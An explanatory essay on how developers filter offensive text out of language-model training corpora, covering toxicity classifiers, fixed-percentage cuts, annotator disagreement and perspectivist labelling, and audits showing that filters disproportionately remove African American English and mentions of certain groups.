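Perspective's scores also change over time, because Jigsaw retrained the model without always announcing it. Researchers found this out when they rescored RealToxicityPrompts, a set of text openings for testing language models, with a later version of Perspective. About 10,000 openings changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed the other way, which cut the number labelled toxic by 49%. A curator who filtered a corpus at the same threshold before and after the update could have removed very different sets of documents.

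Perspective is still running in early December 2026, but Jigsaw stopped considering requests for access in February and will not help users move to another service. Its influence will continue after it closes through classifiers trained on Jigsaw's labelled comments. Hartmann and colleagues point out that Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative, was trained on three sets of them. According to its documentation, Detoxify scores profanity as toxic "regardless of the tone or the intent of the author". Dolma's classifiers were also trained on Jigsaw comments.

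Even so, classifiers often disagree. Stranisci and Hardmeier applied three of them to sentences from Common Crawl that mention named people. Perspective flagged 459 sentences, an open tool called profanity-check flagged 2,155, and Dolma's hate classifier flagged 2,649. Profanity-check flagged 90% of the sentences that Perspective did, but only 36% of those that Dolma's classifier did. Thresholds probably explain some of the difference, since the researchers required a score of at least 0.8 from Perspective and profanity-check. Nobody labelled the sentences by hand, so the comparison doesn't show which tool was right. Still, two curators using different classifiers may both say they removed toxic text when they removed mostly different sentences.

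### Removing the top 5%

A curator can decide in advance what share of documents to remove instead of choosing a score threshold. In *Apertus*, Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) did this for a family of open models from Switzerland. They trained a separate toxicity classifier for each of nine languages, including English, Chinese and Portuguese, and removed the 5% of documents with the highest scores in each language.

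Most of the training examples came with ratings for five kinds of harm, such as religious bias and violence. The team counted a text as toxic if its ratings added up to more than zero. Because toxic texts were scarce, the team discarded enough harmless ones to make each training set half toxic. The classifier uses an existing multilingual model to convert a document into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and a small neural network turns those numbers into a score.

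A fixed cut has a consequence that no classifier can avoid. Suppose that a language has a million documents and that 1% of them, 10,000, are truly toxic. The rule removes 50,000. Even if the classifier ranks every toxic document above every harmless one, 40,000 of the removed documents are harmless, which is four fifths. If it finds only 7,000 of the toxic documents, 43,000 of the removed documents are harmless, or 86%. In general, if a share *p* of the documents is toxic and the curator removes a larger share *r*, then:

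harmless share of what is removed ≥ 1 − *p* ÷ *r*

With *p* at 1% and *r* at 5%, this gives 1 − 0.2, or 80%. The cut can also be too small. If 10% of the documents in a language are toxic, removing 5% of the documents leaves at least half of the toxic ones in the corpus. Because Apertus uses the same 5% for all nine languages, the error will differ between languages unless they contain equal shares of toxic text.

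The rule still has a practical advantage, because a percentage cut uses only the order of the scores, which can be useful even when their size is misleading. Scores from a classifier trained on a half-toxic sample are hard to interpret. Suppose that a score of 0.9 correctly means a 90% chance of toxicity in such a sample, or odds of 9 to 1. In a corpus where only 1% of documents are toxic, the starting odds are 1 to 99 instead of 1 to 1, so the same evidence gives odds of 9 to 99, or about an 8% chance that the document is toxic. Whether 5% is the right percentage to cut depends on how much harmless text the curator is willing to lose. A developer with trillions of tokens may not mind losing 5% of them, provided that the harmless text lost isn't concentrated in the writing of particular groups.

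The toxicity filter also doesn't cover the whole corpus. Hernández-Cano and colleagues exempted computer code, mathematics and two collections of educational web pages, which they considered filtered already. They applied the filter to only the 20 languages with the most text, out of the 1,811 that Apertus draws on.

### Does quality filtering remove offensive text?

Exempting educational pages makes sense only if filtering for quality also removes toxic text. Quality classifiers are not trained on examples of abuse. For GPT-3, OpenAI trained one to recognise text resembling Wikipedia, books and pages recommended on Reddit, and removed pages that were too different. Such a filter would probably reject the flight advertisement, and perhaps the greeting, but keep the sentence about medicine, which is grammatical and sounds like an essay.

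Stranisci and Hardmeier built two filters of this type. They trained each on 50,000 random web pages and 50,000 good documents, which came from Wikipedia for one filter and from pages recommended on Reddit for the other. They then measured how many sentences each filter kept, both overall and among those that word lists or toxicity classifiers had flagged. The Wikipedia filter kept 85% of all sentences but more than 90% of the flagged ones. The Reddit filter kept 55% overall and 69% of the flagged ones. Both filters were therefore more likely to keep a flagged sentence than an average one, and removing the same number of sentences at random would have eliminated more of the flagged ones.

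The test covered only sentences that mentioned a named person, and the software that flagged them makes the mistakes described above, so some of the flagged text that the filters kept may have come from good articles about slavery or sex education. The two filters also favored text resembling Wikipedia and pages recommended on Reddit, while the Apertus team used classifiers that score educational value, which may behave differently. Still, the test is good evidence that a well-written corpus can contain offensive text.

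The other arguments for quality filtering are disputed. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) reports that, with enough training, models with at least 330 million parameters predicted text better when trained on an unfiltered pool than on the output of any of five filters. The pools held at most 10 billion tokens, far fewer than a commercial corpus.

### Language models and people as judges

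A large language model can follow written instructions, so a curator can tell it to distinguish a quoted insult from a sincere one. But the model is too slow and expensive to run on every page of a large corpus, so developers often have it label a sample and then train a cheaper classifier on those labels.

*Tucano 2 Cool* (2026) describes a way to detect toxic text in GigaVerbo-v2, a Portuguese corpus. Its developers had Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from Alibaba, rate 700,000 documents for toxicity on a five-point scale. They then trained several small classifiers on these ratings and tested them on 20,000 documents they had set aside. The best classifier scored 0.60 on F1, a measure that accounts for both missed cases and false alarms and has a maximum of 1. When the developers reduced the five points to two categories, the score rose to 0.70. Both scores measure agreement with Qwen's ratings,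 including any mistakes in them.

The developers separated the 2.9 million documents with a toxicity score above 3 from GigaVerbo-v2, which removed about 0.8% of the documents and left 372 million. Portuguese is also one of Apertus's nine languages. If 0.8% were the true share of toxic pages in Apertus's Portuguese data, roughly 85% of the pages removed by the 5% rule would be harmless. This comparison is only rough because the two teams define toxicity differently and GigaVerbo-v2's pages had already passed other filters.

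Another way to save money is to use the language model only for hard cases. *CuratorKIT* (2026), a toolkit for preparing post-training data, first runs Detoxify, which gives each text six scores for different kinds of toxicity. In the sample settings, the software accepts a text if its highest score is below 0.1 and rejects it if the score is above 0.5. It can send everything in between to a language model. The developers suggest raising the lower limit to 0.2 for clinical, legal or social science text, because otherwise too many harmless passages on sensitive subjects would go to the expensive language model. However, if Detoxify scored the invented court judgment at 0.6 because of the slur, the software would reject it before the language model could take the quotation marks into account.

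People can also notice quotation marks, but they read slowly. Someone working 2,000 hours a year and spending one minute on each document would need 3,100 years to review GigaVerbo-v2. Curators therefore give people smaller tasks. For BLOOM, a multilingual model from 2022, language researchers chose websites worth crawling at organised events. In other projects, people label training examples for classifiers or check a sample of the text a filter has removed.

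In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) checked four filters, including C4's word list and Dolma's classifier. Two linguistics students read 500 sentences from Common Crawl and said whether they would remove each one, and what harm might follow from keeping or removing it. The students would have kept 88.5% of the sentences that the filters flagged. One of these, flagged by Dolma's classifier, described how people examine warts by scraping off a little rough skin. A student objected that removing it would lose health information. All four filters also failed to flag an advertisement for sexual webcam shows that had been marked for removal.

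The share of acceptable text among everything these filters remove may differ from 88.5%, because the researchers deliberately chose many sentences on which automated systems disagreed, and those are likely to be the hard cases. Only two readers judged the sentences, and they disagreed on 15% of them. They also judged single sentences, whereas C4's rule deletes whole pages. If the sentence about warts came from a long medical article, a page-level filter would have removed the rest of the article too.

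### Developers who kept offensive text

Some developers have considered these methods and decided against them. DeepMind left offensive text in Gopher's corpus in 2021, and Meta did the same for Llama 2 in 2023. One of Meta's reasons was that a model trained on hate speech is more useful for classifying it. Also in 2023, the developers of RefinedWeb, the web corpus used to train the Falcon models, blocked adult sites by address but avoided toxicity classifiers because the classifiers' errors could introduce biases.

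The reasons support different policies. A curator worried about biased classifiers can remove text by other means, as in RefinedWeb. A curator who wants a model to recognise hate speech has reason to object to any filter that removes it, but might accept one if examples of hate speech could be added later in training.

Llama 2 and RefinedWeb are poor guides to what developers do now. Stranisci and Hardmeier list Llama 3 (2024) under safety policies, meaning that Meta applies its own internal definition of harm. DCLM-Baseline, a widely used English web corpus, still uses RefinedWeb's simple rules. But *OPEN-1B* (2026) explains that DCLM-Baseline adds a quality classifier, whereas RefinedWeb's makers had wanted to keep learned filters to a minimum.

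Other curators keep offensive text but label it or set it apart. OSCAR labels adult pages, and GigaVerbo-v2 publishes its 2.9 million toxic documents as a separate collection for research on detecting toxicity in Portuguese. Researchers can then study the material, but a model trained only on the main collection doesn't learn from it.

### What recent developers disclose

Stranisci and Hardmeier found that developers have become less open about how they filter harmful text. The earliest models in their survey had no such filters. After 2021, when a widely read paper by Emily Bender and colleagues criticised the contents of large corpora, more developers built filters and some published them. Since then, attention has moved to post-training, and most developers no longer release their filtering programs or the results. The survey found no mention of a filtering strategy for ten models or model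 families, including DeepSeek-V3 and Mixtral, though their developers may still have filtered their data. Google mentions filtering in its report on Gemma, but says little more than that it used "heuristics and model-based classifiers to remove harmful or low-quality content".

Several projects from 2026 are more informative, though most of them set out to be open, while the survey drew mainly on highly ranked models. Their methods differ. The German developers who use UT1 also remove profane text with word lists. *FLUX* (2026), an English corpus, blocks adult sites by address but has no list of bad words among its rule-based filters. It favors removing bad lines over discarding whole documents, but does this for menus and other boilerplate, not for insults. For *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026), a model trained mainly on English and Chinese web pages, developers combined an address filter with a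 classifier for sensitive content.

Even in a fully open project, the treatment of offensive text can be hard to trace. OPEN-1B describes itself as a training run that anyone can audit, and it lists the three filters its own team applied. One selects pages by educational score, one checks the licence and size of code files, and one drops empty documents. For all other filtering, the project relies on the teams that built the four collections it combines. Readers who want to know what happened to a page containing a slur have to read those teams' documentation too.

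*Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) is closer to the pattern in the survey. It describes automated filters for "not safe for work" content and personal data, and promises more targeted detection of particular harms in future. Because the Apertus team published its 5% rule, outsiders can calculate how much harmless text the rule must remove for any given share of toxic pages. Beam's description is too general for that calculation.

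## When people disagree about what is offensive, is that noise?

Toxicity classifiers learn to predict the labels that annotators give to comments. Annotators often disagree, and most datasets keep only the majority label. Discarding a minority vote improves the label if that annotator misread the comment, but makes it worse if they understood something the others missed.

### From tweets to labels

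Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues (2017), in *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language*, built a dataset that many later detectors have used. They sampled about 25,000 tweets containing terms from the HateBase lexicon and paid online workers to sort them into hate speech, offensive language that is not hate speech, and neither. The guidelines defined hate speech as language that expresses hatred towards a group or is meant to demean, humiliate or insult its members. They also told workers to consider context, because a word alone, however offensive, does not make a tweet hate speech. At least three people labelled each tweet. The researchers used the majority label and dropped tweets without one, which left 24,802.

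| Label | Majority chose it | Everyone chose it |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 5% | 1.3% |
| Offensive only | 76% | 53% |
| Neither | 16.6% | 11.8% |

Annotators were unanimous on about 70% of the tweets labeled "offensive" or "neither", but on only about a quarter of those labeled "hate speech". This may be partly because rare labels tend to get fewer unanimous votes. The classifier the team trained on these labels gave a milder label to almost 40% of the hate speech.

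*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) examined the same boundary in another dataset, HateXplain, and found that 42.6% of all disagreement was between "hate" and "offensive". Three labels form three pairs, so an even spread would put about 33% of disagreement on each. This boundary is harder than the others, but it accounts for less than half of the disagreement.

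### Cohen's kappa

The simplest measure of agreement is the percentage of texts that two annotators label the same way. This is misleading when one label dominates, since two people who call nearly everything acceptable will agree most of the time whether or not they read carefully. Cohen's kappa corrects for that:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

For example, two annotators might label the same 100 comments. Both call 5 of them offensive and 85 acceptable. They disagree on the other 10, of which each calls a different 5 offensive. They agree on 90 comments, so observed agreement is 0.90. Each annotator marks 10% as offensive. If they had labelled at random at that rate, both would say "offensive" 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time and "acceptable" 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time, so chance agreement is 0.82.

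κ = (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) = 0.44

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. An annotator who marked all 100 comments acceptable without reading them would agree with either of the others 90% of the time, but would have a kappa of 0.

Better guidelines don't always raise agreement much. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) notes that low agreement is common even under detailed guidelines, citing work on German hate speech. A low kappa also doesn't show why annotators disagreed, since two tired annotators can produce the same kappa as two attentive ones with different standards.

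### Two views of a split vote

On the standard view, every text has one correct label, which annotators sometimes get wrong. If each annotator is right 80% of the time, a majority of three is right about 90% of the time and a majority of five about 94%. This only works if a correct label exists and annotators make their mistakes independently. According to *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (2025), the assumption of a single true label has long dominated machine learning, and removing disagreement from datasets is widespread.

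In *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing*, Basile, Cabitza and colleagues (2021) named the opposing view data perspectivism. They argue that developers should stop relying on majority-vote labels and include annotators' perspectives in the data. On this view, a split vote can reflect a real difference between readers that extra votes won't remove.

Here is how five invented annotators might judge three of the passages about the Tarvish. Only Ada and Ben are Tarvish.

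| Passage | Ada | Ben | Cat | Dan | Eve | Majority label | Share saying "offensive" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forum comment | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Offensive | 1.0 |
| Greeting between friends | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Offensive | 0.6 |
| Sentence about medicine | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | Not offensive | 0.4 |

After a majority vote, the hostile comment and the friendly greeting have the same label. The claim that the Tarvish are unfit for medicine counts as harmless. Ada and Ben lost both split votes, and the finished dataset doesn't record their disagreement. If Eve was skimming, her two careless answers decided two of the three labels.

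A developer can keep more of this information by training on the share of votes, often called a soft label. With a share *q* and a predicted probability *p*, the usual loss is −*q* ln *p* − (1 − *q*) ln(1 − *p*), which is lowest when *p* equals *q*. Training on the soft label pushes the prediction for the greeting towards 0.6, while training on the majority label pushes it towards 1. A filter that removes text scoring above 0.7 would keep the greeting with the soft label and remove it with the majority label. But the soft label still doesn't record that the two dissenters were the Tarvish ones, which the dataset can only show if it keeps each person's answer.

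### Dialect and missing context

Researchers have documented a similar problem with African American English, a dialect common among Black Americans. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, used software to estimate the probability that each tweet in the Davidson dataset was in this dialect. The probability correlated with the "offensive" label at 0.42. They then trained a classifier on the dataset. Among test tweets that annotators had not called offensive, it wrongly flagged 46% of those in the dialect and 9% of those in white-aligned English.

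The correlation doesn't show that the annotators were wrong. Every tweet was in the dataset because it contained a listed term, and the tweets in the dialect may simply have contained more swearing. An experiment by Sap and colleagues is stronger evidence because it held the text constant. They collected five judgements on each of 1,351 tweets from each of three separate groups of workers. One group saw only the tweet, the second also saw its likely dialect, and the third was asked to consider the author's likely race. These are the percentages answering "yes" for tweets in African American English:

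| Question | Tweet only | Told the dialect | Asked to consider race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could it offend anyone? | 42.5% | 33.1% | 30.1% |
| Does it offend you? | 26.9% | 23.2% | 18.0% |

All of these changes were statistically significant except the drop from 26.9% to 23.2%. The researchers acknowledge that some workers may have given milder answers to avoid seeming prejudiced. Even so, the experiment shows that some labels depend on information the annotators were not given. Averaging more votes from people who see only the tweet would give a more precise estimate of a judgement made without that context.

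The workers agreed with one another 76% of the time on the first question and 74% on the second, but the kappas were 0.48 and 0.30. These figures imply that chance agreement was about 54% on the first question and 63% on the second, so agreement beyond chance was much lower on the second question even though the percentages were similar.

### What annotators believe

A later study, *Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021), asked 641 Americans to rate 15 posts and then fill in questionnaires about their attitudes. Five posts were prejudiced against Black people, five were harmless posts in African American English, and five merely contained swearwords.

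People who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs rated the prejudiced posts as less racist, with a correlation of −0.57, which accounts for about a third of the variation in annotators' average ratings of those posts. People who thought hate speech does serious harm rated them as more racist (0.53), and people with more traditional values found the swearwords more offensive (0.25). Race mattered less than belief, with Black annotators rating the prejudiced posts 3.85 out of 5 for offensiveness on average and white annotators rating them 3.59. The two groups did not differ measurably on the posts in African American English.

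Fifteen hand-picked posts can't represent the web, so the team also had 173 people rate 571 posts, with six ratings per post. Annotators with more racist beliefs again gave prejudiced posts milder ratings, though the link was weaker. In this set, more conservative annotators gave higher racism ratings to posts containing a slur that many Black Americans have reclaimed. For the prejudiced posts, Perspective API's scores had a correlation of 0.29 with the racism ratings of annotators who scored high on racist beliefs and 0.17 with those of annotators who scored low. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

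People in the same demographic group disagree about what is offensive almost as often as people from different groups. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*, analysed three datasets with many annotators per text. No single demographic trait explained more than 6.2% of the variation in how people labelled the same text. Two people from the same group agreed at most 3.1 percentage points more often than two people from different groups, while overall agreement ranged from 63% to 71%. Most disagreement is between individuals, and these figures cannot show whether someone who labels a text differently from their group holds a different view or made a mistake.

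### Slips, misreadings and convictions

Some labels are plainly mistakes. Davidson and colleagues found that workers had given the hate speech label to a tweet that applied a sexist insult to curiosity, apparently because they took curiosity for a person. Workers also gave that label to a tweet calling for a boycott of a sports team over its racist name. The researchers suspected that the workers had skimmed both tweets.

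Researchers can catch some careless annotators by their behaviour. For *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) had 123 Americans judge the safety of a chatbot's last reply in 350 conversations, most of them attempts to provoke it. Every rater judged every conversation, whereas most annotation projects use three to five raters per conversation. The published data include all the ratings. The team checked how often each person finished in less than a half, a third or a quarter of the median time of 120 seconds, and whether anyone gave every conversation the same label. It excluded 19 of the 123 from its analysis.

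These checks work well against people who don't read. However, the second could also exclude a sincere rater who thinks nothing in the set is unsafe, and neither detects someone who reads carefully but misunderstands the task. Aroyo and colleagues say more work is needed to separate sincere disagreement from error.

Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, tried to do that with the DICES ratings. They used a language model to mark which of a long list of features each conversation contained, such as a false claim by the user or a change of subject by the chatbot. Software then learned a short set of rules that reproduced each rater's labels. The researchers compared these rules with rules learned from experts' labels, which revealed the first two sources of disagreement below. They found the third by comparing rules learned for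 different demographic groups:

- **Misreading the task.** Some raters marked a conversation unsafe whenever the user said something harmful, although the instructions asked about the chatbot's reply.
- **Unclear guidelines.** Some thought that changing the subject was an inadequate response to a harmful remark, and the guidelines didn't say whether it was enough.
- **Different values.** Millennial raters objected when a chatbot responded kindly to a claim that the Earth is flat and then moved on. Older raters mostly accepted it.

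The remedies are better training, clearer guidelines and a decision about whose values to follow. These overlap, since rewriting a guideline often means choosing between values. For instance, a rule against "offensive language" leaves open whether it covers a judge quoting an insult. The analysis also appears to include the 19 raters whom the DICES team excluded, so some of its rules may reflect careless clicking.

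In DICES, the experts and the majority of raters disagreed on 34% of conversations. In most of these (30% of all conversations), the experts said "unsafe" and the majority said "safe". Misreading cannot explain this gap, the largest in DICES, because raters who blamed the chatbot for the user's words would have made the majority more likely to say "unsafe". Experts are not always stricter, however. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026) cites a study in which amateurs labelled more text as hate speech than experts did.

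Another method is to ask the same people again. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, give the example of two annotators judging "You're being ridiculous". If one says "offensive" both times and the other says "not offensive" both times, they have different standards. An annotator who changes answers between sessions may have made a mistake, or the remark may be too ambiguous to settle.

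In one study, four annotators judged whether one sentence follows from another and explained their answers. Two months later, they reviewed everyone's answers, including their own, without knowing who had written them. The odds that an annotator had departed from the consensus were nine times as high on ambiguous items as on other items, but the odds that annotators rejected their own earlier answers were about a third lower on the ambiguous items. Many of the departures therefore look like considered readings. The first result is less surprising because the researchers identified ambiguous items partly from the pattern of answers. The results may also be different for judgements about offence than for judgements about logic.

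Few studies estimate how much disagreement is error. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites a study of two datasets in which people chose the better of two chatbot answers. Annotators disagreed on over 30% of the examples, and pure error accounted for fewer than a quarter of those cases. If hate-speech labels were similar, most disagreement would not be noise, but keeping every label would still preserve many mistakes.

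### Predicting who will object

If a dataset records who gave each label, a developer can train a model to predict how particular people would judge a new text. *Jury Learning* (2022) describes a system that predicts each annotator's rating and lets a developer choose whose predicted ratings count, as if selecting a jury. Its predictions for individuals were off by an average of 0.61 on a toxicity scale from 0 to 4, substantially better than those of a version given only the groups each annotator belonged to. A newer system, described in *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025), performed about as well on toxicity, did better on safety ratings, and trained roughly twice as fast.

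Group membership is more useful for predicting averages than for predicting individuals. Wang and colleagues treat a person's judgement as the sum of three parts:

judgement = general view of the text + shift for the person's group + individual remainder

The remainder is large for one person, with variance σ², but averaging over *n* people reduces its variance to σ²/*n*. Suppose 60% of one group and 50% of another find a text offensive. Knowing someone's group barely helps predict that person's answer, but the difference would be obvious with 1,000 people from each group. In the experiments, giving language models the annotators' demographic traits raised accuracy for individuals only from 0.587 to 0.589, but cut the squared error for group averages from 0.263 to 0.230.

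These methods tend to do worst on the people whom majority voting already leaves out. *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 algorithms on 46 datasets and found larger errors for annotators who disagreed more with everyone else. The number of texts an annotator had labelled made no significant difference. Muhumuza and colleagues found a similar pattern on HateXplain, where an ordinary classifier was about 80% accurate on posts where annotators agreed and 58% on disputed ones. Modelling each annotator separately widened the gap from 22 points to 28. Careless annotators are also hard to predict, so some of the dissenters in these studies may have been guessing.

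### Language models as annotators

Many developers now use language models to produce labels, but this doesn't remove the disagreement. Oesterling and colleagues had five models judge whether answers about drugs and weapons were safe, and every pair disagreed on 10% to 20% of the answers. The labels can also depend on irrelevant details. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* cites research in which models changed their hate-speech labels in response to cues about place or persona.

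*Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (Brown, Atreja and colleagues, 2025) tested whether three models from 2024 agreed more with some groups of annotators than with others when labelling toxicity, offensiveness and politeness. The models agreed more often with white annotators in the offensiveness data and with non-white annotators in one of the toxicity datasets, but the gaps were small and agreement was not consistently higher for any group. The best predictor of whether a model would agree with a given annotator was how much the human annotators agreed with one another.

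A model that shows no consistent favouritism may still misjudge what each group thinks. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) reports using GPT-5.2, without human ratings, to estimate how offensive different age groups find comments. A good method would produce ranges that contain the true group average at least 90% of the time. GPT-5.2's ranges did so 11.7% of the time, and 13.3% when it was told to answer as a member of the group. Two methods that corrected the model's labels with some human ratings reached 95%. On this evidence, a curator can use a model to reduce the number of human ratings needed, but will still need some.

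### The filter still has to decide

A filter either removes a passage or keeps it, so a perspectivist curator eventually has to turn the ratings into a decision. The simplest way is to set a threshold on the share of people who object. A threshold of 0.5 reproduces the majority vote. In the invented example, the curator would remove all three passages at 0.3 and only the forum comment at 0.7.

No threshold would remove the sentence about medicine and keep the greeting, because more people objected to the greeting. To do that, the curator has to give some annotators' votes more weight. Oesterling and colleagues suggest adding the rules of under-represented groups to those of the majority, so that a text counts as unsafe if any group would call it unsafe. This method is meant to include groups like the Tarvish, and it would remove the sentence about medicine, which insults them. But it would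 still delete their conversations that use the greeting, because added rules can only make more texts count as unsafe.

Perspectivism also doesn't establish that every perspective should count equally. The annotators who scored high on racist beliefs were probably sincere and consistent, and a dataset meant to describe how people react should record their ratings accurately. A curator filtering out prejudice does not have to follow those ratings, but that decision needs a moral justification, which better statistics cannot provide.

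One defensible choice is to give more weight to the people a passage is about. Counting only Ada and Ben would reverse both disputed labels, but it would also leave each decision to two people, who happen to agree in this example. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* starts from the hypothesis that members of a targeted community will often disagree with one another about text containing slurs.

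## Whose writing do the filters remove?

If a filter wrongly flags greetings between Tarvish friends as abuse throughout a web crawl, a model trained on the corpus gets few examples of how the Tarvish talk among themselves. It is hard to check whether real filters do this, because web pages rarely identify the people who wrote them. Researchers have had to use indirect evidence, such as the dialect of a page, the people it names, or what its owner says on an "about me" page.

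### The C4 audit

Most later work builds on the audit by Dodge and colleagues, who compared C4 with a version made without its word list. To see whose English the list had removed, the researchers used software that assigns each document to one of four varieties:

| Variety of English | Share of documents the list removed |
|---|---|
| African American | 42% |
| Hispanic-aligned | 32% |
| Other | 7.2% |
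| White-aligned | 6.2% |

A document classed as African American English was therefore almost seven times as likely to be removed as a White-aligned one. Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*, used the same software and counted 447,032 African American English documents without the list and 280,604 with it. That is a removal rate of 37%, fairly close to the 42% in the audit, but these documents made up only about one in 180 of all those the list removed. Most of the removed text was White-aligned. African American English's share of the corpus, already small, fell from about 0.11% to under 0.08%.

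Dodge and colleagues also looked at whom the removed pages were about. They searched for 22 patterns of words that refer to gender, sexual orientation, race or religion, and measured how strongly each was linked to removal:

PMI = log (share removed among documents with the mention ÷ share removed among all documents)

PMI stands for pointwise mutual information. If the list removes 8% of all documents but 24% of those containing a particular word, the ratio of the two rates is 3 and the PMI is positive. If the word makes no difference, the ratio is 1 and the PMI is 0. Words for sexual orientations, including "heterosexual", had the highest PMI. The researchers read a sample of 50 removed documents that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay", and found that 22% and 36% respectively were neither offensive nor sexual. Most of these pages were the kind the list was meant to catch, but a sizeable minority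 were about topics such as same-sex marriage.

Some developers still used word lists after the audit advised against them. *The Lucie-7B LLM and the Lucie Training Dataset* (2025) describes a multilingual corpus whose developers applied C4's rules, including the one against pages with toxic words, to some of their web text.

### Guessing a dialect from single words

The dialect figures depend on a model that Blodgett, Green and O'Connor described in *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media* (2016). They started with 59.2 million tweets from 2013 with map coordinates. For each tweet, they looked up the percentages of white, Black, Hispanic and Asian residents in the census area it came from, which typically had between 600 and 3,000 people. They then averaged these percentages over each user's tweets to get a rough profile of the user's neighbourhood.

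The model then learned a vocabulary for each of the four groups. It assigns every word in a tweet to a group by multiplying two numbers:

chance of a group ∝ (how common the word is in that group's vocabulary) × (other words in the tweet assigned to the group + 10 × the group's share of the neighbourhood)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". "Talmbout", for "talking about", is 810 times as common in the African American vocabulary as in the others, so it is almost enough to determine the model's estimate by itself. With a word like "library", the estimate would depend on the rest of the tweet and the neighbourhood. Web pages don't come with a neighbourhood, so for C4 the model used only the words.

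The model does well on tweets. Of 31 spellings that reflect African American pronunciation, 30 were more common in the vocabulary it matched to African American English. Constructions like "I be tripping" were 12 times as frequent in tweets by users it matched to African American English as in tweets by users it matched to white English.

On web pages it does much worse. Deas and colleagues asked three native speakers of African American English, all with training in linguistics, to judge 1,054 texts from C4 that the model had put in that category. The annotators found features of the dialect in 45% of the texts to which the model gave a probability between 0.5 and 0.6, but in only 23% of those above 0.9. Many of the others were lists of search terms or rappers' names, which share words with the dialect but are not examples of it.

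The figure for Hispanic-aligned English is even less reliable. An early version of the model with only two categories put Spanish words in the African American vocabulary, and the four-category version put them in the Asian one. Blodgett and colleagues were unsure what the Hispanic and Asian categories represented and left both out of their analysis of dialect, but the C4 audit uses the Hispanic one.

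The method may also create part of the gap. C4's list includes a slur that many Black Americans have reclaimed. The filter deletes every page that uses it, and those pages are probably also more likely to be classified as African American English. A test based on grammar avoids most of this problem. Deas and colleagues used a separate tool to detect 17 constructions, such as "he at home" for "he is at home", and found that all of them became rarer after filtering. The list therefore seems to remove the dialect disproportionately, but 42% is a poor estimate of how much of it is lost. The figure also doesn't measure how much of Black Americans' writing is lost, since many of them don't write in the dialect and some people who do are not Black.

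### The people named in removed text

Stranisci and Hardmeier counted the people whom pages mention rather than guessing who wrote the pages. They used Wikidata, the database linked to Wikipedia, to compile records of 10.8 million people, with details such as gender and country of birth. They matched these records to names in five samples of Common Crawl, each with about 100,000 documents, and measured what share of the mentions seven filters would remove. "Post-colonial" here includes minorities in Western countries, such as African Americans.

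| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4's word list | 2.3% | 1.6% | 4.2% | 3.0% |
| HateBase word list | 0.4% | 0.6% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Perspective | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% |
| Profanity-check | 0.21% | 0.22% | 0.89% | 0.52% |
| Dolma's hate classifier | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| Quality (like Wikipedia) | 15.1% | 17.2% | 12.7% | 11.2% |
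| Quality (like pages recommended on Reddit) | 44.6% | 42.6% | 33.1% | 33.4% |

C4's list removed mentions of Western women almost twice as often as mentions of Western men, while the two quality classifiers removed mentions of Western men more often. Stranisci and Hardmeier conclude that filters for offensive text systematically make women less visible. Those filters did remove mentions of women at higher rates, but for Perspective the difference is two mentions in 10,000.

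The effect on the corpus as a whole is also small. Before any filtering, women accounted for 21.5% of the mentions. At the rates in the table, C4's list would lower that share to 21.2%, while the Reddit-based quality filter would raise it to 24.7%. Both changes are far smaller than the existing gap between mentions of men and women on the web.

Occupations explain some of the gap. Among Western women, the word lists and toxicity classifiers most often removed pornographic actors, an occupation that isn't among the five most common in the unfiltered text. Stranisci and Hardmeier accept that removing such material is not necessarily bad. But the same lists would also delete a news report about an actress's sex discrimination case, and the table doesn't distinguish between the two. It also covers only people notable enough to have a Wikidata entry, and a page about a woman may well have been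 written by a man.

### Four filters and three guardrails

A second audit, by Stranisci and colleagues, covered broader references to identity, such as "trans woman" or "Guatemalan". It tested four filters: C4's word list, HateBase, Dolma's classifier and HateBERT, a model trained on posts from banned Reddit communities. It also added tests of three guardrails, which are models that check what people type into a chatbot and what it answers. These were Meta's Llama-Guard, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard and an academic model called MD-Judge.

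The researchers split about 100,000 Common Crawl documents into sentences and set aside the 72,659 that at least one filter had flagged. Among these, they worked out how often each system flagged sentences that mentioned a given group:

| System | Transgender | Cisgender | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4's word list | 76.8% | 48.5% | 61.4% | 47.3% |
| HateBase | 3.5% | 5.7% | 6.0% | 6.0% |
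| Dolma's classifier | 20.5% | 23.0% | 25.5% | 23.5% |
| HateBERT | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Llama-Guard | 38.1% | 21.5% | 30.1% | 19.4% |
| MD-Judge | 48.1% | 33.0% | 43.3% | 31.3% |
| Qwen3Guard | 68.3% | 43.6% | 56.5% | 42.1% |

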